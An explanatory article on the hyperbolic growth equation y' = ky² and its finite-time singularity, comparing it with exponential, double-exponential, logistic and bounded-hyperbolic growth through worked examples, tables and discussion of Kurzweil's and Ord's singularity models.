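# The growth equation y' = ky² and its finite-time singularity, compared with exponential and logistic growth

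## What does the equation y' = ky² say, and why is it called accelerating returns?

The equation y' = ky² describes hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself. In exponential growth, that percentage stays fixed. The solution of y' = ky² grows past every finite size before a particular date, while an exponential remains finite at every date. Researchers have fitted curves of this family to historical world population and economic output, and more recently have used them to model what might happen if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems.

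An ordinary bank deposit at 2% grows by 2% a year whether it holds $1,000 or $4,000. Suppose a second bank sets its interest rate in proportion to the balance, paying 2% on $1,000, 4% on $2,000 and 8% on $4,000. At those three balances, the ordinary deposit earns interest at $20, $40 and $80 a year, while the second earns $20, $80 and $320. Doubling the balance doubles the yearly interest at the first bank but quadruples it at the second, because the second deposit follows y' = ky², where growth depends on the square of the balance.

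Here y is the size of the quantity and t is time. The derivative, y', is the speed at which y changes at a given moment. It is the limit of the change in y over a time interval, divided by the length of the interval, as the interval shrinks towards zero. For $1,000 growing at 2% a year, y' is $20 a year. Many authors write dy/dt or ẏ instead of y'.

The relative growth rate, y'/y, is the speed of growth as a share of the current size. Here $20 a year divided by $1,000 gives 0.02, or 2%, per year. The dollars cancel, so one can compare the relative growth rates of quantities with different units, such as a population and an economy. On a graph of the logarithm of y against time, the relative growth rate is the slope of the curve, so a constant rate gives a straight line. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, plotted world population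 and world output this way and took the curves' upward bend as a sign of faster-than-exponential growth.

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double from its current size. At a constant relative growth rate, it equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by that rate, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in roughly 35 years, whatever its size. If the banks credit interest continuously, the size-linked deposit takes only 25 years to grow from $1,000 to $2,000, because its rate rises from 2% to 4% as it grows. It then takes another 12.5 years to reach $4,000.

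### Constant, falling and rising growth rates

The table compares the two equations with the logistic equation, the standard model of growth with a limit, K. The figures use k = r = 0.02 and K = 8.

| Growth | Equation | Relative growth rate | At size 1 | At size 2 | At size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y' = ky | k | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Logistic | y' = ry(1 − y/K) | r(1 − y/K) | 1.75% | 1.5% | 1% |
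| Hyperbolic | y' = ky² | ky | 2% | 4% | 8% |

Capital K is the level at which a logistic curve flattens, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. The constants k and r control how fast y grows. In the exponential equation, k is a rate per year. In y' = ky², it is a rate per year per unit of size, so its value depends on the unit. For example, if k is 0.02 for a deposit measured in thousands of dollars, it is 0.00002 for the same deposit measured in dollars.

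What separates the three is how the relative growth rate responds to size: it stays constant in the exponential, falls in the logistic and rises in the hyperbolic equation. The calculus textbook that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes writes growth in general as y' = c(y)·y, where c(y) is the relative growth rate at size y, and divides the labour accordingly. Finding c(y) is a problem for biologists, and solving the equation is a problem for mathematicians. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) uses a straight line for c(y), so that

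y'/y = a + by.

Suppose the relative growth rate depends linearly on size, so that y'/y = a + by. Growth is exponential if b is zero, logistic-type if b is negative, and reaches infinity in a finite time if b is positive. The equation y' = ky² is the case where b is positive and a is zero, which makes the relative growth rate directly proportional to size. If a is not zero, the relative rate still rises linearly with size, but doubling the size no longer doubles the rate. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* calls such curves "pseudo-hyperbolic".

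The logistic equation starts out close to the exponential. *The Logistic Equation*, a chapter of a Macmillan calculus textbook, points out that the two differ only by the factor (1 − y/K), which is near 1 while y is small compared with the ceiling K. Multiplying out the logistic equation gives y' = ry − (r/K)y², which contains the same square as the hyperbolic equation but with the opposite sign. According to the MIT textbook, the square comes from encounters, whose number is proportional to the product of two populations' sizes, or to y² within a single population. In the logistic equation these encounters are competition and slow growth, whereas hyperbolic growth would need encounters that speed it up.

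The equation y' = ky² belongs to a wider family, y' = ky^p, which economists often use and which Toby Ord (2026) discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. When p = 1, growth is exponential. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When p is above 1, the curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote, a date it approaches but never reaches. Doubling y multiplies y' by 2^p, so when p is above 1, doubling the size more than doubles the growth, which economists call increasing returns.

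### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The equation y' = ky² describes accelerating returns in the plain sense of the words. The interest rate is the yearly return on each dollar in the deposit, and it rises as the deposit grows. Increasing returns are an old idea in economics. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes Alfred Marshall's "law of increasing return", under which more labour and capital generally lead to better organisation, which makes both more efficient. But the "law of accelerating returns" is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's phrase, and his law leads to different equations.

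Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution builds each stage with the methods the previous stage produced, and that technology continues biological evolution. He concludes that the rate of progress rises exponentially, and so do the "returns", such as the speed and cost-effectiveness of a process. As a process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, which adds a second level of exponential growth. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but a new one takes over before progress stalls. Kurzweil supports the law with a sequence of milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and with the price and speed of 49 calculators and computers.

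His mathematical model concerns computing. V is the power of computers per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He makes two assumptions:

V = C₁W

W = C₂ × (the sum of V over time, from 0 to t)

Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to power. In derivatives, the accumulation becomes W' = C₂V, and putting C₁W in place of V gives

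W' = C₁C₂W.

This is y' = ky, with k = C₁C₂. Kurzweil describes the result as "'accelerating' (i.e., exponentially growing) returns". So in his usage, acceleration means that each year adds more than the year before, which happens in any exponential, even one with a constant percentage growth rate.

He next lets spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to spending times power:

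W' = C₂NV = C₁C₂NW.

The relative growth rate of W is now C₁C₂N, which rises exponentially because N does. W therefore grows double-exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially, apart from an added constant. The formula printed in the 2001 essay instead raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to a multiple of t again, so the logarithm grows only as t² and the relative growth rate rises linearly. Sandberg repeats the t² formula under the name "double exponential". Kurzweil gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Both versions are superexponential, meaning that the relative growth rate rises without limit, but neither reaches infinity at a finite date.

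The curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computing data is a true double exponential, and it shows how far his law is from y' = ky². Under y' = ky², the relative growth rate y'/y is proportional to y, so the two would rise by the same factor. Between 1900 and 2000, the fitted computing power per $1,000 rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10^9.4 calculations per second, a factor of about 250 trillion, while the relative growth rate implied by the formula rises from about 17% to about 57% a year, a factor of 3.4.

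The difference is that the rate in Kurzweil's model depends on time, because spending grows at a steady pace regardless of knowledge, while in y' = ky² it depends on the size of the quantity. Sandberg sees no clear reason why resources should not grow with knowledge, for instance because knowledge enriches the economy that pays for the computers. If spending N is proportional to knowledge W, then N times W is proportional to W², and Kurzweil's equation becomes y' = ky². Sandberg also expects a finite-time singularity from any positive feedback of knowledge on resources. This is slightly too strong, because if N grows only with the logarithm of W, the result is again a double exponential.

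The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed exponents between 1 and 2 with Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge. An exponent of 1 gave exponential growth, and Moravec (2003) recalled in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, "I was surprised that merely setting it to 2 produced a singularity." In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil lists the same equation, W' = W², and notes that it leads to a singularity. He doesn't adopt it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he reads the trends so far as double-exponential. He prefers a growth term of W × log W, arguing that doubling a network's size makes it more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable.

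The argument from the data is stronger here than the argument from finite resources. A double exponential would also outgrow any finite stock of matter and energy, although it would not become infinite at a finite time. Finite resources therefore mean that neither curve can continue forever, but they don't determine which fits better until then.

### The two senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a growth curve has a finite-time singularity if there is a date before which it exceeds every finite value. The technological singularity is a supposed transformation of human affairs by technology, and most versions of it involve no such date. The word was in use for this purpose by 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge's essay of 1993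 coined the full term, and by the time of Sandberg's survey it had at least nine meanings:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965.
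- Superintelligence: an intelligence greater than the human kind comes into existence.
- Prediction horizon: change becomes so fast, or the new minds so superior, that people today cannot foresee what follows.
- Phase transition: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when artificial intelligences succeed humanity.
- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis forces a different dynamic.
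- Inflection point: technology or the economy follows a logistic curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration gives way to deceleration.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time.

Infinite progress is the only version of the singularity that matches the mathematics literally, and Sandberg remarks that few, if any, people find it plausible. The one possible exception he finds is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that a collapsing universe reaches an infinite state of information, though even there the end never arrives in subjective time. The inflection-point version corresponds to the logistic equation, which has no singularity.

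Kurzweil's Singularity is of the accelerating kind. He describes it as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", and adds that mathematically "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". This description is still imprecise, because an exponential curve has no distinct steep phase. The point where it seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the graph, and moves later if the graph is redrawn for a later period.

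Sandberg complains that the shared word "singularity" has led critics to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Most people who work with singular equations expect them to fail before the singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the modelled quantity will become infinite. One of Johansen and Sornette's fits to world population implied an infinite number of people at the singular date, which they called clearly impossible on a finite Earth. They kept the fit and took the date as a sign of a coming change of regime.

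## Why does it outrun every exponential and reach infinity at a fixed date?

Separation of variables, a standard technique of first-year calculus, gives the exact solution of y' = ky². One writes y' as dy/dt and moves everything that contains y to one side and everything that contains t to the other:

dy/y² = k dt.

Integrating both sides gives

−1/y = kt + C.

The constant C depends on the starting size. If the quantity has size y0 at time 0, then C = −1/y0, and rearranging gives

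1/y = 1/y0 − kt.

So the reciprocal, 1/y, falls along a straight line. It starts at 1/y0, loses k every year and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(k·y0).

As 1/y shrinks to zero, y exceeds every finite value, so t* is the singular date. Putting t* into the solution gives its usual form:

y = 1/(k(t* − t)).

The size is inversely proportional to the time left before the singular date, so its graph is a hyperbola. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solutions that Blow Up* (2011) solves the simplest case, where k and y0 both equal 1, and the solution has a vertical asymptote at time 1.

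A quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows by 2% a year has k = 0.02. Its reciprocal starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year, so it reaches zero after 50 years. The quantity in year t is therefore 50/(50 − t). Under 2% exponential growth, the reciprocal loses 2% of what remains each year, so it never reaches zero.

The product k·y0 is the relative growth rate at the start, g0, and the singular date is 1/g0. The value of k depends on the unit used to measure y, but g0 and the singular date do not. At any later moment, the time remaining is the reciprocal of the current relative growth rate. In year 45 the quantity in the example has size 10 and grows at 20% a year, so 1/0.2 = 5 years remain.

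### Doublings that take half as long each time

To double from size y, the quantity has to bring its reciprocal down from 1/y to 1/(2y). At a loss of k per year, that takes 1/(2ky) years. A quantity twice as large therefore doubles in half the time. In the example the doubling times, in years, add up to a finite number:

25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 + … = 50.

After ten doublings the size is 1,024, and infinitely many more doublings fit into the roughly 18 days that remain. An exponential also doubles infinitely often, but each doubling takes the same time, so the total time has no limit.

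The table compares the hyperbola with two exponentials that start from the same size. One grows at 2%, the hyperbola's initial rate, and the other at 20%.

| Year | Hyperbola | Its relative growth rate | 2% exponential | 20% exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.65 | 148 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 2.12 | 1,808 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 2.40 | 6,311 |
| 49.951 | 1,024 | 2,048% | 2.72 | 21,812 |
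| 50 | infinite | infinite | 2.72 | 22,026 |

The hyperbola must overtake any exponential before year 50, because every exponential is still finite then, but it can do so very late. Its relative growth rate passes 20% in year 45, when its size is 10 and the 20% exponential is at about 8,100. It overtakes that exponential only about 20 hours before year 50. A 10% exponential stays larger until about four months before year 50, and a 5% exponential until about year 44.6. Anyone observing the hyperbola may therefore never see it overtake a given exponential.

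### The far side of the singular date

The formula 50/(50 − t) still produces numbers after year 50, such as −5 in year 60, but they have nothing to do with the quantity that started at 1. NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a set of course notes, explains why with a curve that starts at 1/3 and becomes infinite at time 3. The formula gives −1 at time 4, but the true solution can't fall from 1/3 to −1 because y' equals a square and so is never negative. MIT OpenCourseWare treats the two branches of the hyperbola as separate solutions, since no continuous path connects them. The solution that starts at 1 therefore does not exist at or after year 50, and the equation can't be used to predict what happens to the quantity from then on.

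A computer can easily miss the date. The simplest numerical methods for differential equations advance in small steps of fixed length, and a finite number of steps can add only a finite amount. The same is true of real feedback that works in discrete steps. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (Polyanin and Shingareva, 2017) describes how these methods fail for equations of this family. Explicit methods, which compute each value from the one before, continue past the singular date and soon produce numbers too large for the machine. Implicit methods, which use the slope at the end of each step, produce negative values even before the date. The usual remedy is to change the variables so that nothing becomes infinite. For y' = ky², one can track 1/y, which follows a straight line.

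### Other exponents

The same steps solve y' = ky^p for any exponent p above 1. Separating and integrating gives

1/y^(p−1) = 1/y0^(p−1) − (p − 1)kt.

This time a power of the reciprocal falls along a straight line, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/((p − 1)·k·y0^(p−1)) = 1/((p − 1)·g0),

where g0 = k·y0^(p−1) is again the initial relative growth rate. The size at time t is

y = y0·(t*/(t* − t))^(1/(p−1)).

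Polyanin and Shingareva reach the same date. Smith and Moore, in a lesson on the Mathematical Association of America's website, write the exponent as 1 + r, which makes it easier to see the role of r, the excess over 1. Johansen and Sornette point out that a singularity follows if the relative growth rate rises with any positive power of the size, so any positive r is enough, however small.

The table applies the formula to a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year.

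| Exponent p | Singular date | First doubling | Length of each later doubling, compared with the one before | Time left at size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 34.7 years | 100% | unlimited |
| 1.1 | year 500 | 33.5 years | 93% | 251 years |
| 1.5 | year 100 | 29.3 years | 71% | 3.2 years |
| 2 | year 50 | 25 years | 50% | 18 days |
| 3 | year 25 | 18.75 years | 25% | 13 minutes |

A lower exponent delays the singularity and spreads the growth more evenly over time. With p = 3, the quantity reaches 1,000 only 13 minutes before the singularity at 25 years. With p = 1.1, it reaches 1,000 about halfway to the singularity. As p approaches 1, the curve approaches the exponential. In the 2% example, the curve with p = 1.1 is at 2.87 in year 50, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. Moravec wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, started from size 1 with k = 1, and found a singularity at time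 n, so a larger n brings the exponent closer to 1 and delays the singularity.

Kurzweil writes in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* that a higher exponent brings the singularity closer. This is true if the initial relative growth rate stays the same, as in the table, but can be false if k stays the same instead. With k = 1 and a start of 0.1, the singular date is 10 for p = 2 but 50 for p = 3, because cubing a number below 1 makes it smaller than squaring it does. If the unit were chosen to make the start 10, again with k = 1, the singularity would come sooner for p = 3. Comparing exponents therefore makes sense only at a stated growth rate.

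### How small errors move the date

The estimated singular date depends on estimates of g0 and p, so an error in either causes an error in the date. Around p = 2 and g0 = 2%, the effect is moderate. An initial rate of 1.9% instead of 2% moves the date from year 50 to 52.6, and an exponent of 1.9 instead of 2 moves it to 55.6. If the rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 2.1% and the exponent anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, the date could fall anywhere from year 43 to year 58.

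Near p = 1, a small change in p moves the date a lot, because the formula divides by p − 1. If the exponent is 1.1 ± 0.05, the singularity could come at any time between year 333 and year 1,000. If it is 1.1 ± 0.1, the singularity could come as early as year 250 or never.

Estimating the date from data is also difficult because curves with different exponents can fit the same data but become infinite at different times. Suppose we know only that a quantity was 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 25. The hyperbola with p = 2 passes through both points and becomes infinite in year 50. A curve with p = 1.5 and an initial growth rate of 2.34% also passes through both, but becomes infinite in year 85. Between the two points, the curves never differ by more than about 3%. An exponential growing at 2.77% passes through the same points, stays within about 6% of the hyperbola between them, and never becomes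 infinite. With data covering only one doubling and measurements that may be off by 6%, all three curves are possible.

Data that span many doublings separate the curves better, but not always well enough. Johansen and Sornette called direct fits to their long historical series "highly degenerate" because many combinations of exponent and date had almost the same error. When they left the date free, their fit to world population gave 2078, with an exponent corresponding to p of about 1.5, while the paper's headline date is 2052, give or take ten years.

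The formula also assumes that k is constant. If k varies over time, 1/y falls each year by that year's k, and a singularity occurs only if these losses eventually add up to 1/y0, which is 1 in the 2% example. If k falls in a straight line from 0.02 to zero over 80 years, the losses total 0.8, so 1/y stops at 0.2 and y levels off at 5. The decline in k would have to take at least 100 years for a singularity to occur. Polyanin and Shingareva solve an equation of this kind, y' = (b − t)y², and find a threshold for b below which the solution peaks and then shrinks.

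A slow, steady decline in k can also prevent the singularity. If k in the example shrinks by 2% a year, the solution is exactly the 2% exponential. If it shrinks by 1% a year, the singularity still comes, in year 69. So the y² term produces a singularity only if k doesn't decline too quickly.

### A test for any growth law

Many growth laws are not powers of y. For a general law y' = f(y), one can work out how long the quantity takes to climb. It grows at speed f(y) when its size is y, so it needs a time of dy/f(y) for a small gain dy. Adding up these times from the starting size to infinity gives

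t* = ∫ dy/f(y), from y0 to ∞.

If the integral is finite, the quantity reaches infinity at that date; otherwise it remains finite at every date. Mathematicians call this Osgood's criterion, after W. F. Osgood's 1898 paper. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits him with the test, while *On Singularities in Cosmic Inflation* (2015) describes his result as being about whether an equation has a unique solution. The two problems are closely related because uniqueness can depend on whether a solution can leave a resting point in a finite time, and an integral of the same form, taken near that point, determines whether it can.

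*Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states that the test requires the function f to be positive from the starting size upwards and locally Lipschitz. Locally Lipschitz roughly means that the growth speed has no infinitely steep changes.

For f(y) = ky^p with p above 1, the integral gives the date found earlier. For the exponential, f(y) = ky, each doubling of y adds 0.693/k to the integral, so the total is infinite.

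The requirement that f be positive matters when something works against the growth, because whether a singularity occurs can then depend on the starting size. Suppose the quantity in the example also loses 1% of its size every year, so that y' = 0.02y² − 0.01y. It now grows by 1% a year at first, and the integral puts the singularity in year 69 instead of year 50. If it started at exactly 0.5, gains and losses would cancel and it would stay at that size. From any smaller start, it would shrink towards zero. An NYU problem has the same form, y' = y² − y, and only starts above 1 lead to a singularity.

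Polyanin and Shingareva offer two rules that avoid computing the integral. A singularity is certain if f(y) eventually grows at least as fast as y raised to some fixed exponent greater than 1. They also state that a singularity is possible only if f(y)/y, the relative growth rate, tends to infinity as y grows. The second rule is correct for any f that never decreases, but slightly too strong in general. For example, f(y) could equal y² except in a series of ever narrower dips, in each of which it falls as low as y. The relative growth rate would keep returning to 1, but the quantity would pass through the dips so quickly that the integral would remain finite.

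As Ord stresses, the test depends on f as a whole, not on its behaviour at any one size. Changing f over a limited range of sizes, while keeping it positive, moves the singular date but cannot create or remove a singularity. Data cover only a limited range, so they can show that growth has followed a power of y up to now, but whether the integral is finite depends on sizes that nobody has yet observed. People who extrapolate a fitted hyperbola to its singular date assume that the same power law continues.

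### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Within the family y' = ky^p, everything that grows faster than an exponential has a singularity. That is a peculiarity of the family. Ord's counterexample is

y' = y·log(y),

where log is the natural logarithm. The relative growth rate is log(y), which rises without limit, so the growth is superexponential. To solve the equation, let u = log(y). The derivative of log(y) is y'/y, which here equals log(y), so

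u' = u.

The logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, and the quantity itself grows double-exponentially:

y = y0^(e^t).

A quantity y that grows at the rate y·log(y) is finite at every date. The integral test confirms this, because the integral of 1/(y·log(y)) is log(log(y)), which tends to infinity as y grows, although extremely slowly. The starting value has to be above 1, since at exactly 1 the logarithm is zero and the quantity never changes.

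To compare this curve with the earlier ones, we can add 1 to the logarithm and write y' = 0.02y(1 + log(y)), which only changes the unit in which y is measured. Now y starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year. It reaches 5.6 in year 50, 595 in year 100 and about 2 × 10²³ in year 200. By year 500 it has 9,566 digits. The hyperbola with p = 1.1 becomes infinite in that same year, but it trails for practically the entire time. It is only 165 in year 200, and it takes the lead about 10⁻⁹⁵⁴ of a year before it becomes infinite.

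Other growth laws come even closer to having a singularity. Multiplying y·log(y) by log(log(y)) gives triple-exponential growth, and multiplying by one more nested logarithm gives quadruple-exponential growth. None of these laws has a singularity, but raising the last factor in any of them to any power above 1 makes the integral finite and produces a singularity.

Ord argues that a real process could fall into this gap, though he concedes that the gap is narrow. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of y' = ky^p because p has to be exactly 1, and growth proportional to y·log(y) might look even less likely. Ord replies that this judgement assumes a power law, and that a product of y and log(y) could arise naturally if the two factors had different causes. He imagines a population of AI researchers who improve AI and so add to their own number, each contributing in proportion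 to the logarithm of the total because they learn a little from one another. He also concedes that duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth out of the gap.

A quantity's growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the logarithm of the quantity would grow with the square of time, without a singularity. Under y' = ky², the relative growth rate is 1/(t* − t), which climbs ever more steeply as t approaches the singularity at t*.

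Singular curves also differ widely from one another. All five equations in the table start at 1 with 2% growth, and the last three reach their singularity in year 50.

| Equation | Year 25 | Year 45 | Year 49 | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y' = 0.02y | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.66 | none |
| y' = 0.02y(1 + log(y)) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.28 | none |
| y' = 0.02e^(y−1) | 1.69 | 3.30 | 4.91 | year 50 |
| y' = 0.02y² | 2 | 10 | 50 | year 50 |
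| y' = 0.02y(1 + log(y))² | 2.72 | 8,103 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | year 50 |

In the last equation, 1 + log(y) follows the 2% hyperbola, so y grows as the exponential of a hyperbola. In the third, the size is 1 plus the logarithm of the same hyperbola, and almost all of the growth comes at the very end. One year before the size becomes infinite, it is still smaller than the double exponential, which never becomes infinite.

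## How does it differ from logistic growth in its turning point and time scale?

Like y' = ky², the logistic equation, y' = ry(1 − y/K), has an exact solution. The constant r is the relative growth rate when y is tiny compared with the ceiling K. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes the speed of growth as proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth that remains.

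Dividing one by the other gives the ratio y/(K − y), which makes the equation easy to solve. The relative growth rate of this ratio is y'/y + y'/(K − y), and this equals exactly r when y' follows the logistic equation. The ratio therefore grows exponentially:

y/(K − y) = (y0/(K − y0))·e^(rt).

Solving for y gives

y = K/(1 + A·e^(−rt)), where A = (K − y0)/y0.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, has a ceiling of 10 and grows at first by 2% a year. The factor (1 − y/K) is 0.9 at the start, so r must be 0.02/0.9, or about 2.22% a year. With A = 9, the size in year t is 10/(1 + 9e^(−0.0222t)).

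### The logistic's midpoint and its clock

The inflection point is the moment when absolute growth per year stops rising and starts to fall. The logistic's absolute growth, ry(1 − y/K), is zero at y = 0 and y = K and highest halfway between them. The inflection point is therefore at K/2, whatever the value of r, as Tsoularis (2001) notes in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*. The quantity reaches K/2 when A·e^(−rt) equals 1, at time log(A)/r, which is about 99 years in the example. By then absolute growth has risen from 0.02 to 0.056 a year, although the relative growth rate has fallen from 2% to 1.1%.

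The curve is symmetric about this point. A given number of years after the midpoint, the quantity is as far below the ceiling as it was above zero the same number of years before. In the example, the quantity is 2.5 in year 49 and 7.5 in year 148. It starts at 1 and reaches 9 in year 198.

A logistic also has one fixed time scale, 1/r, which is 45 years here. As y goes from 10% to 90% of the ceiling K, the ratio y/(K − y) rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This ratio grows exponentially at rate r, so the rise takes log(81)/r, or about 4.4/r, regardless of the ceiling's height.

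The hyperbola has no inflection point. Differentiating y' = ky² gives y'' = 2kyy' = 2k²y³, which is positive at every size, so the absolute growth rate always rises. The hyperbola also has no fixed time scale, because its doubling time is always half the time left to t*. With 2% initial growth, it repeats its course from year 25 at twice the size and twice the speed.

ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* uses one formula, exp(t/(1 + γt)), to represent all three kinds of growth. It gives an exponential if γ is zero, a curve with a ceiling if γ is positive and a singularity if γ is negative. The analogy is useful, but only the exponential case is exact. With γ = −1, the formula gives the exponential of a hyperbola, which grows much faster than the hyperbola. With γ = 1, the absolute growth rate falls from time zero onwards, so the curve lacks the S shape of a logistic that starts well below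 its midpoint.

### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no special date, so the "knee" that many people see in it depends on the scale of the graph. Modis points out that the knee disappears on a logarithmic scale.

A curve's apparent knee can be defined as the point where it reaches a tenth of the graph's height. The 2% exponential reaches that point in year 115 on a graph that goes up to 100, and in year 230 on one that goes up to 1,000. The two graphs look the same apart from the dates. The hyperbola's knee also moves with the scale, from year 45 on the lower graph to year 49.5 on the taller one, but it can never move past year 50.

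### A hyperbola with a ceiling

Multiplying the hyperbolic equation by the logistic's braking factor gives a bounded hyperbola:

y' = ky²(1 − y/K).

While y is small compared with K, the equation y' = ky²(1 − y/K) is almost the same as y' = ky². As y approaches K, growth slows toward zero. The relative growth rate, ky(1 − y/K), peaks at y = K/2. The absolute growth rate, ky² − ky³/K, peaks later, at y = 2K/3, where its derivative with respect to y, 2ky − 3ky²/K, is zero.

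Tsoularis discusses a wider family of equations that Blumberg introduced because the logistic's inflection point is fixed at K/2. Blumberg's equation is y' = ry^α(1 − y/K)^γ, and its inflection point is at αK/(α + γ). Setting α to 2 and γ to 1 again gives 2K/3. Keeping γ at 1 but changing the exponent from 2 to p puts the peak of absolute growth at pK/(p + 1) and the peak of relative growth at (p − 1)K/p. For p = 1.5, the peaks are at 60% and 33% of K. For p = 1, the curve is logistic and relative growth peaks at size zero, so it only falls as y increases.

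Separating variables gives the time the bounded hyperbola takes to reach any size y:

t = (1/k)·(1/y0 − 1/y) + (1/(kK))·log(y(K − y0)/(y0(K − y))).

The bounded hyperbola's time is the sum of the time an unbounded hyperbola with the same k would take (the part before the plus sign) and the time a logistic with r = kK would take (the part after it).

If the curve starts at 1, has a ceiling of 10 and initially grows by 2% a year, its relative growth peaks at 5.6% a year after about 46 years. Its absolute growth peaks in year 51 at 0.33 a year, six times the plain logistic's peak, which comes in year 99. The table shows these two curves and their counterparts without a ceiling, all starting at 1 and initially growing by 2% a year.

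| Year | Logistic, K = 10 | Exponential | Bounded hyperbola, K = 10 | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 3.64 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 6.25 | infinite |
| 60 | 2.97 | 3.32 | 9.04 | none |
| 100 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 10.00 | none |

Numerical analysts use the bounded hyperbola as a test problem. MathWorks' *Ordinary Differential Equations, Stiffness* uses y' = y² − y³, the case k = K = 1, as a simple model of the ball of flame on a newly lit match, where y is the ball's radius. A flame that starts at a small radius δ grows slowly until close to time 1/δ, the singular date of the unbounded curve, then quickly rises to 1 and stays there. The formula for t gives the time for each size. Finding the size at each time requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w, which Burkardt's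 *flame ode* uses to write the exact solution.

The flame shows how abruptly a bounded hyperbola can turn. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 9,997 units of time to reach 10% of its ceiling, and only another 13 to reach 90%. A logistic with r = 1 and the same start takes 7 units to reach 10% and another 4.4 to reach 90%. So a logistic's slow start and main rise are of similar length, while a bounded hyperbola can spend almost all of its time near the bottom. The ceiling does give the bounded hyperbola a fixed time scale, since its rise from 10% to 90% always takes about 13.3/(kK), but this does not determine how long the slow start lasts.

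### What a rise and fall in relative growth can show

In plain logistic growth, the relative growth rate falls from the start. A rate that rises and then falls therefore rules out the plain logistic and makes a bounded hyperbola a candidate. World population is the best-known case. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, finds that its relative growth rate rose linearly with population size, peaked at about 2.1% in 1962 and then declined.

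The inflection point's position is much weaker evidence, because several S-shaped curves don't have it at K/2. Tsoularis covers the Gompertz and Richards curves in the table, both common in biology.

| Curve | Equation | Inflection point, as a share of K | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | y' = ry·log(K/y) | 37% | falls throughout |
| Logistic | y' = ry(1 − y/K) | 50% | falls throughout |
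| Richards, with exponent 4 | y' = ry(1 − (y/K)⁴) | 67% | falls throughout |
| Bounded hyperbola | y' = ky²(1 − y/K) | 67% | rises to K/2, then falls |

This Richards curve and the bounded hyperbola reach their turning points at almost the same fraction of the ceiling, but only the bounded hyperbola has a relative growth rate that rises for a time.

A product of logistic curves can't have a period of rising relative growth rate either, because its relative growth rate is the sum of its factors' rates, which all fall from the start. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, suggest that recent gains in AI could come from such a product, with one curve for the underlying language models and one for their trained ability to reason step by step. They prove that a product of evenly staggered logistics grows exponentially up to the first inflection point,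 more and more slowly until the last one, and then levels off.

Unlike a single logistic curve, a sum of logistic curves can have a relative growth rate that rises before it falls. Suppose a total starts as two equal parts, one growing at 1% and the other at 3%. The total grows at 2% at first, but its rate climbs towards 3% as the faster part comes to dominate. If both parts later reach ceilings, the rate falls again, without any hyperbolic growth. A rise and fall therefore points to a bounded hyperbola only if the data don't combine processes that grow at different speeds.

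### Why early data cannot separate the curves

After 10 years, the 2% hyperbola exceeds the 2% exponential by about 2%. The gap is 12% after 20 years and 21% after 25. An exponential whose starting value and rate are adjusted to fit the hyperbola can stay within 12% of it over two doublings and within 36% over a tenfold rise. With measurement errors of 10%, one would therefore need data covering well over two doublings to distinguish the curves with any confidence.

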